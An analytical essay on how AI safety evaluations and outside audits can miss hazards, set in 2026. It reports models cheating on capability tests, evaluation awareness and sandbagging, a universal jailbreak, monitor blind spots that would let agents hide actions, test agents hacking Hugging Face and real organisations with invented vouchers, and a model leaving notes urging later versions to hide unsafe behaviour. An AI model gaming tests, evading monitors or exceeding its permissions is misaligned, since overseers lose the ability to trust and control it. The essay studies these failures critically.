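A model can pass a safety evaluation because it seems too weak to be dangerous, or because its safeguards seem strong enough to contain it. When testers measure ability, a low score is reassuring, so anything that holds the score down, including a lack of effort by the testers, makes the model look safer.

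### Tasks that stand in for the threat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would have taken an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. But the network lacked the defensive software that many real companies run, so AISI concluded only that the model might be able to attack small, poorly protected networks it already had access to.

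A proxy test can also make a model look weaker than it is, and two proxies for the same skill can disagree. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on questions about failed virology experiments but fell short of the expert baseline on questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. Both tests are proxies for practical laboratory skill, and neither takes place in a laboratory. OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology. This was prudent, because a company that relied on the second test alone could have found a reason not to.

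Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, he says it is very difficult to make sure that evaluation results reveal much about a model beyond the settings in which it was tested.

Developers can make evaluations more realistic by basing them on real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the last reply again. It does the same with its own staff's coding sessions, using a simulator to imitate the computer systems the model would act on. Another model, shown pairs of one real and one simulated session, identified the real one 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

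This method is much closer to real use than a set of puzzles, but the conversations were with the older model, and people will ask the new one for different things if it can do more. OpenAI acknowledges that the method sometimes gives significantly biased estimates. For a related model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it would investigate disparities between its offline evaluations and its tests with live users.

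### Faulty graders and three estimates

A person or, more often, software has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. GPT-5.5 appeared to get worse at avoiding hateful content, scoring 0.868 compared with its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. People usually investigate a bad score like this one, but they are less likely to notice when a grader wrongly passes answers.

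Models can also score well without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules about what it may attack. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried, unprompted, to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

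AISI reads the records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating made one important measurement of an AI model nearly useless. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

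| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three ways of scoring an attempt in which a model cheated are unsatisfactory. Counting it as a failure can underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for breaking the test. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

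METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon also had incompatible readings, but they accepted the one that allowed them to continue.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in model capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable way to judge an ordinary model, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in capability, which is one of the main things a safety evaluation should catch.

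### Too little effort and too few runs

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better instructions, extra training or longer runs could produce better ones. AISI let GPT-5.5 process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt to attack a simulated network, and its performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might therefore succeed where the testers recorded a failure.

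Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks in one set that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, could not conclude much from the rest. For one biology test, OpenAI therefore also reported the score the model would have had if every refusal had counted as a success.

Testers also run out of time. NPR reports that SecureBio had four working days to test a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary.

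Even a well-designed task can mislead if testers run it only a few times. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, there was about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten attempts would fail, and AISI would then have recorded the model as unable to complete the attack.

Misconduct can be much rarer than that. In the replayed coding sessions, OpenAI's monitoring software gave 0.01 per cent of GPT-5.5's responses the second-highest severity rating for misconduct. At that rate, a service producing a million responses a day would have about 100 such cases daily, but a test of 1,000 responses would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A test of that size with no cases is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000, by the same rule that applies to years without an explosion.

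To test whether the monitor would notice kinds of misconduct that nobody had described to it, OpenAI deleted one category at a time from its instructions. The monitor still gave 95 per cent of the serious cases at least a middling rating, but fewer than half received the rating at which staff normally read the record. OpenAI says it is adding stages to catch more of these cases, but until it does, unlisted kinds of misconduct are the most likely to go unread.

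### The version that people use

AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping criminals with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

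OpenAI had other evidence from outside testers it hired. It reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI had closed the known gaps, but it is weaker evidence about whether a new team could find another in six hours. A second AISI test would have helped to establish that.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public had only OpenAI's word for the final safeguards. This is slightly too strong if it discounts the outside testers, but OpenAI is also the only source for what they found. Transformer accepts that the safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI can ban suspicious users even if a jailbreak works. The missing test leaves the estimate of the safeguards' strength roughly where it was after OpenAI's own checks, but it does not make GPT-5.5 unsafe.

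Smaller differences between the tested and released versions are routine. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the final one, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. But when OpenAI tested Pro separately on practical biological know-how, Pro scored 81.67 per cent, above the expert baseline of 80 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored below it. By contrast, the battery maker for the Boeing 787 tested a battery that differed from the final design, and nobody repeated the test in time.

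### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested, whereas a relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, checked models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected they were being tested. In 22.1 per cent of samples, GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate awareness that the task might be a test of its conduct. The figure was 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures include only suspicions that the models put in writing.

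Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test but misbehaves in 5 per cent of other situations. If it detects half of the tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.5 per cent. If a later version detects 98 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.1 per cent, and the testers may conclude that the model has become safer, although its behaviour in use has not changed.

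Apollo encountered this difficulty when it tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. It gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 per cent, and the model still scored 99.6 per cent. This result doesn't rule out sandbagging, because the model showed at least moderate awareness that its conduct was being tested in 52 per cent of those samples, and in none of the samples in which it had no reason to score badly. A model that sandbags only when it detects no observer could have produced the same score.

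A model may recognize that it is being tested without changing its behavior, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been driving at the limit. But testers cannot easily tell whether the model is behaving differently because of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that because models understand their situation so well, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

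Hiding the signs of a test is also hard. In April, AISI reported that an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) had worked out the institute's name from inside a test environment, despite measures to prevent this. The agent had also inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI found this and reported it to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

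The first half of this argument assumes that serious misconduct is about as visible as petty cheating, which nobody has shown. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported suggest otherwise, since they included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. The second half is hard to dispute, but it means that no test result would settle the matter for a developer. METR thought that ruling out a model that had learned to evade monitoring would require deeper access to the company's internal systems than a normal pre-release evaluation provides. Mallen is more optimistic about current models. He told NPR there was now fairly strong evidence that they do not cheat in pursuit of any long-term goal beyond the task.

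### Tests that reached real organisations

Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be. This is sensible as long as the model cannot reach anything outside the test, a condition that did not hold at OpenAI in July 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the evaluation's sealed environment beforehand. That validation had not revealed flaws that the agents later found.

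OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- In early July, the security team dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, repaired the affected system and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of that work did not know how significant the earlier signs were.

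Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July finally led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. Different people held different parts of the evidence, so this resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy more than a decision to ignore a known danger.

OpenAI also had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

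METR's June review had cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use as reassuring. The monitoring may have worked well where OpenAI applied it, but a reader could easily have assumed that it also covered the dangerous evaluations.

METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and June and the alert of 19 July.

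The incident is weak evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous to use, because OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same evaluation. It is much stronger evidence of hazards inside the company, because an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. A process for deciding what is safe to release could have worked perfectly and still missed the hazard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) had argued six months earlier that auditors should examine internal use for this reason.

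On 28 July, two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had acted against real people or organisations 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human volunteer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

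AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so nothing had escaped from a sealed environment. The institute had assumed that the agents would use the access only for downloading tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the problem three days after the behaviour began.

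AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. Mistaking the real world for an exercise is the reverse of evaluation awareness, and it may lead a model to do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Four organisations reported such incidents in one summer, so carelessness at a single laboratory is unlikely to explain them. These evaluations created some of the danger they were supposed to measure, just as NASA's leak checks had probably damaged the seals they were meant to protect.

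### Differences from a refinery or an aircraft

AI developers revise their products within months, sometimes within days. The RAF's Nimrod changed over three decades, and its safety case still failed to reflect the changes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true.

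Safety tests can't cover every use of an AI model, because people use the same model to write letters, diagnose illnesses and run other software, and they keep finding new uses after the tests are over. A relief valve has only one job, so an engineer can write down the conditions it must meet. Groups of AI agents working together are even harder to assess than a single model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation to the result at each step.

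Engineers also understand why steel holds, but nobody can yet explain in comparable detail why a model gives a particular answer. Developers therefore rely heavily on what the model writes while reasoning, and this record can be incomplete. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 received medical questions that included the patient's guess at the diagnosis. The guess made the model more likely to choose that diagnosis, but its written reasoning often expressed caution about the guess and did not cite it as evidence. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

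Software is easier to test repeatedly than a dam or an aircraft. Nobody can rebuild the Brumadinho dam a hundred times to see how often it fails, but AISI ran the same challenge 122 times on seven models. Evaluators can also recreate the behaviour behind a past incident to test safeguards and newer models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI turned the behaviour into a new evaluation and used it to compare safeguards. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation for unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, similar to what an agent had attempted in July. Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

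Repeating an evaluation reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a flawed method. A model that recognises a test will probably recognise it again when the test is repeated. In several of AISI's July runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, and more runs with the same instructions would have repeated the mistake. Evaluators also need time to read the results. AISI still checks by hand for cheating before it publishes a capability result, and it warns that pressure to keep pace with new releases may leave too little time for these checks.

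## Can outside auditors see hazards that AI developers have come to accept?

AISI worries that the pace of new releases will leave too little time for its own checks, and the pressure is greater inside the companies that make the models. Barkett and colleagues call this production pressure. It is one of four conditions they find in the histories of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and believe are now present in AI development. The others are false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. If they are right, a company could complete all its safety processes and still drift towards a disaster, because the people running them would have come to see the warning signs as normal.

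An outside auditor might notice warning signs that a company's staff have grown used to. A tester can attack the model or its safeguards to find flaws that the company has overlooked. But when staff already know about a hazard and have decided to tolerate it, an auditor has to find out what they knew, what limit they had set and whether they moved it. At NASA, the evidence was in memos, waivers and anomaly reports. At an AI company, it would probably be in monitoring records, internal messages and what employees remember.

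### Four claims about AI companies

Barkett and colleagues claim that people who argue for caution at AI companies now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before Challenger's launch. The works they cite, mostly theoretical studies of technology races along with histories such as one of the atomic bomb, do not describe a particular meeting or release decision where this happened. In two documented cases, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that outside checks did not set the timetable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although AISI had been unable to verify its final safeguards, and SecureBio had only four working days to test GPT-6 Astra. Neither case shows who argued for waiting or what they would have had to prove.

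False assurance is easier to document. In the clearest example, AISI let agents use the internet during tests because it had judged the risk acceptable with weaker models. AISI is a government institute with nothing to sell, so this mistake can occur without commercial pressure.

Comparing each model with earlier ones can also give false assurance. In July 2026, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, or covertly working against its developers, than the comparison models (summarised in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). The result is useful, but it reveals little about whether the earlier models were safe enough. If each new model misbehaved 10 per cent more often than the last, no single comparison would look alarming. After ten generations, however, the rate would be 2.6 times the original.

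Test scores can still indicate how a model will behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study, though one by the company itself, in which models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for heeded warnings more often in use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers.

Barkett and colleagues' evidence of structural secrecy comes largely from safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. One was Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models behave as intended, until he left in 2024. These accounts deserve attention, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff. A researcher whose manager dealt with a concern had less reason to leave or to write about it. The scattered warning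 signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in are better evidence of structural secrecy.

The claim about oversight has the most support. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the evaluations and decide whether a model has passed. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees. If anything, AI oversight is weaker, since the FAA had the legal power to ground an aircraft. "Erosion" is also an odd word for the change in oversight, because outsiders had little power over AI companies to begin with and gained some access in 2026.

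Barkett and colleagues write that their evidence is consistent with normalisation but that "consistency is not proof", since researchers also resign and policies also change at a company that is learning. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the organisation stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

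They suggest separating the two explanations by checking successive versions of each company's safety policy to see whether a change followed new safety findings, as learning would predict, or a competitive event such as a rival's launch, as normalisation would predict. This is difficult because rivals launch models so often. If a major model appears every three weeks, two-thirds of all policy changes will fall within two weeks after a launch by chance alone. An auditor who could read the drafts and the arguments about them would be much better able to tell why a policy changed.

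### Decisions that went the other way

Safety worries sometimes override a release schedule. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over such worries because, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that doubts whether OpenAI's nonprofit parent supervises the company independently enough, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but wants to know when and why the committee acted.

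EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also carries a report that Anthropic has postponed its next big training run until at least January 2027, and that it now waits 14 days before letting its researchers use a newly trained frontier model.

Both companies have also disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly report unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and released the first six reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. OpenAI has also disclosed problems in outside testing. In one case, models reached the public internet because a contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured a test that was supposed to be isolated.

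A company that delays its best model gives up revenue, so these decisions are good evidence that people arguing for caution can still win. They are weaker evidence against normalisation, since NASA also grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers but kept flying it with eroded O-rings.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the O-ring damage more closely. OpenAI released the model although METR had found an unusual amount of cheating in June. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also published a finding that the model began, during training, to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The release may have been reasonable, since a model that cheats on a test may do little harm to someone who uses it to write a spreadsheet. An auditor would want to know how much cheating OpenAI had decided to accept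 before it saw the results, and whether it raised that limit afterwards.

The same question arises for GPT-6.2, a later model. OpenAI tested whether it bypassed restrictions or exceeded its permissions, behavior similar to the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. An auditor could compare the limits OpenAI applied to the two models.

### From a promise in September to agreements in November

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators could watch models in training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator with this access would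 have a fair chance of finding a hazard that the company has come to accept.

OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used OpenAI's devices. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In June, before it had this access, METR had cited OpenAI's monitoring as a reason for reassurance.

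This is the best evidence so far that access helps. But OpenAI seems to have overlooked the flaws rather than accepted them. The company said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations for the next stage. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, explain their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

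| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Many details were still open in September |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
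| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, where a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | It covers one training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and safety-case documents | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
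| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader study of the company's monitoring, but they haven't yet settled its scope.

### How much the evaluators can see

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones is hardly neutral, because its publisher is suing OpenAI, but its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's study is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

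The limits on talking to employees matter most for accepted hazards. Under Apollo's terms, evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who approaches them and is not on OpenAI's approved list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. On the 737 MAX, some Boeing employees knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. An evaluator under Apollo's terms would have had to involve Boeing before discussing it with any of them who was not on the approved list.

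OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI also has an ordinary reason for caution, because evaluators could take its secrets to a rival.

Apollo was dissatisfied within weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. Nightingale's researchers thought this scope might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

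A rough calculation supports them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model subverts oversight, and that it would do so in only one of five stages of its development, each equally likely. If it does, evaluators who examine one stage and would catch 60 per cent of subversion there have a 12 per cent chance of finding it. If they never raise a false alarm and find nothing, the probability that the model subverts oversight falls only from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent.

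Auditors would also need enough people to make use of more access, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

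thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer study in early 2027 that would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. If it happens, that study would come closest to the question an auditor at NASA should have asked about the O-rings.

### Payment and other business

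Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies have other business together besides the evaluation. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it (Anthropic (2025)). On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Because of the business group, Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

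Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The larger risk is to Accenture's consulting practice built around Claude, whose customers would not want to read that Claude is unsafe. TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil allegedly had a similar worry about their other contracts with Vale.

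Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem. It says the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments, but that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026). Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire declined, according to a report cited by thezvi. He thinks Goodfire's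 role looks much like contract work.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to grant their requests for more access, and can decide whether the larger study in 2027 goes ahead. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. In Gujarat, the plants could not choose their new auditors or decide whether to keep them.

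### What they can publish, and who can stop work

The METR and Redwood researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring, but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what had been removed. Apollo and Transluce negotiated better terms. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but both can tell readers how any removals affected their conclusions. Apollo's agreement also prevents OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

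Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees say. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it could also weaken the most useful evidence. For example, one employee may be the only source for the claim that a team raised its limit after a bad result.

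Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish its findings about that model. If Transluce found a hazard in a model like the experimental one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, the public would not read about it in the report.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the directors on the Safety and Security Committee and can take disagreements directly to them. This may be its most valuable right, since the committee has delayed models before. Transluce's terms don't let it stop a training run or a release itself, and none of the other evaluators has announced that it can. Anthropic said it would keep training and releasing models while its evaluators worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

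Anthropic has had some influence over outside reports too. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that the assessment covered how far the model could speed up AI research, not whether it behaved as its developers intended. Readers who knew only that METR had examined the model could easily miss this limit.

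### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

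Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving information to an evaluator, and OpenAI's motive remains unproven. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information was involved, whether the evaluators were entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators.

The effect on other employees may not depend on the motive. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but if it is roughly accurate, evaluators will hear less from the people who know which hazards the company has accepted. Fear of dismissal would then add to the structural secrecy that Vaughan described.

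Balesni also recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. When the November agreements appeared, Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to withdraw it quietly. The agreements show that OpenAI had not abandoned outside assessment, which some had feared it would do after the dismissals. They also support his point about access, since nobody involved claims that Transluce or Apollo can see what an employee can.

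### California's suit

California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these allegations in court.

If Bonta is right about the culture, the suit will supply the documented decisions that Barkett and colleagues lack. Although the similar number of releases at Texas City was a serious warning, the number of incidents is not enough evidence on its own, because a company that records every minor lapse by its AI agents will reach 80 sooner than one that records only break-ins. The important evidence is what OpenAI's managers did after each incident. Repeatedly finding reasons to classify the same behaviour as harmless would resemble NASA's treatment of foam, but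 a long list might be a sign of good reporting if managers investigated and changed the safeguards.

A lawsuit also has an advantage over an embedded evaluation, because the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce internal messages, whereas Apollo has to ask OpenAI for them. But lawyers look for evidence that helps their side, and the case may take years.

### What the rules ask of an auditor

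The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages AI companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could meet that description by confirming that the controls exist, by checking that staff use them, or by trying to defeat them, as METR and Redwood did. Only trying to defeat the controls does much to test the hazard, and it tests only hazards for which the company already has a control.

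In the same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom, which introduced the idea of these organisations in 2025, wanted governments to license them to test whether AI companies meet specified safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff".

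A licence could make an auditor less dependent, but testing against set criteria still only checks compliance, so it would expose an accepted hazard only if the criteria covered it. If someone had certified the shuttle in 1985 against NASA's own limits, the result would have depended on whether they used the original O-ring design or the later erosion limit. A regulator who writes the criteria can at least stop a company from changing them.

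A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. OpenAI has said it supports the verification provision and would prefer a federal requirement over separate state ones.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce any serious risks they find. They can do this work themselves, so a developer that has grown used to a fault may also decide how serious it is.

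## What would make an audit more likely to expose a hazard?

Outside evaluators need a method that can find a hazard, and somebody needs the power to make managers act on what they find.

### Test what people will actually use

Auditors learn most about a barrier by making it work while they watch, provided they test the version that people will rely on. On 30 April 1999, an American rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the rocket $433 million. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, an engineer preparing the flight software had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, and the rocket's upper stage lost control of its roll.

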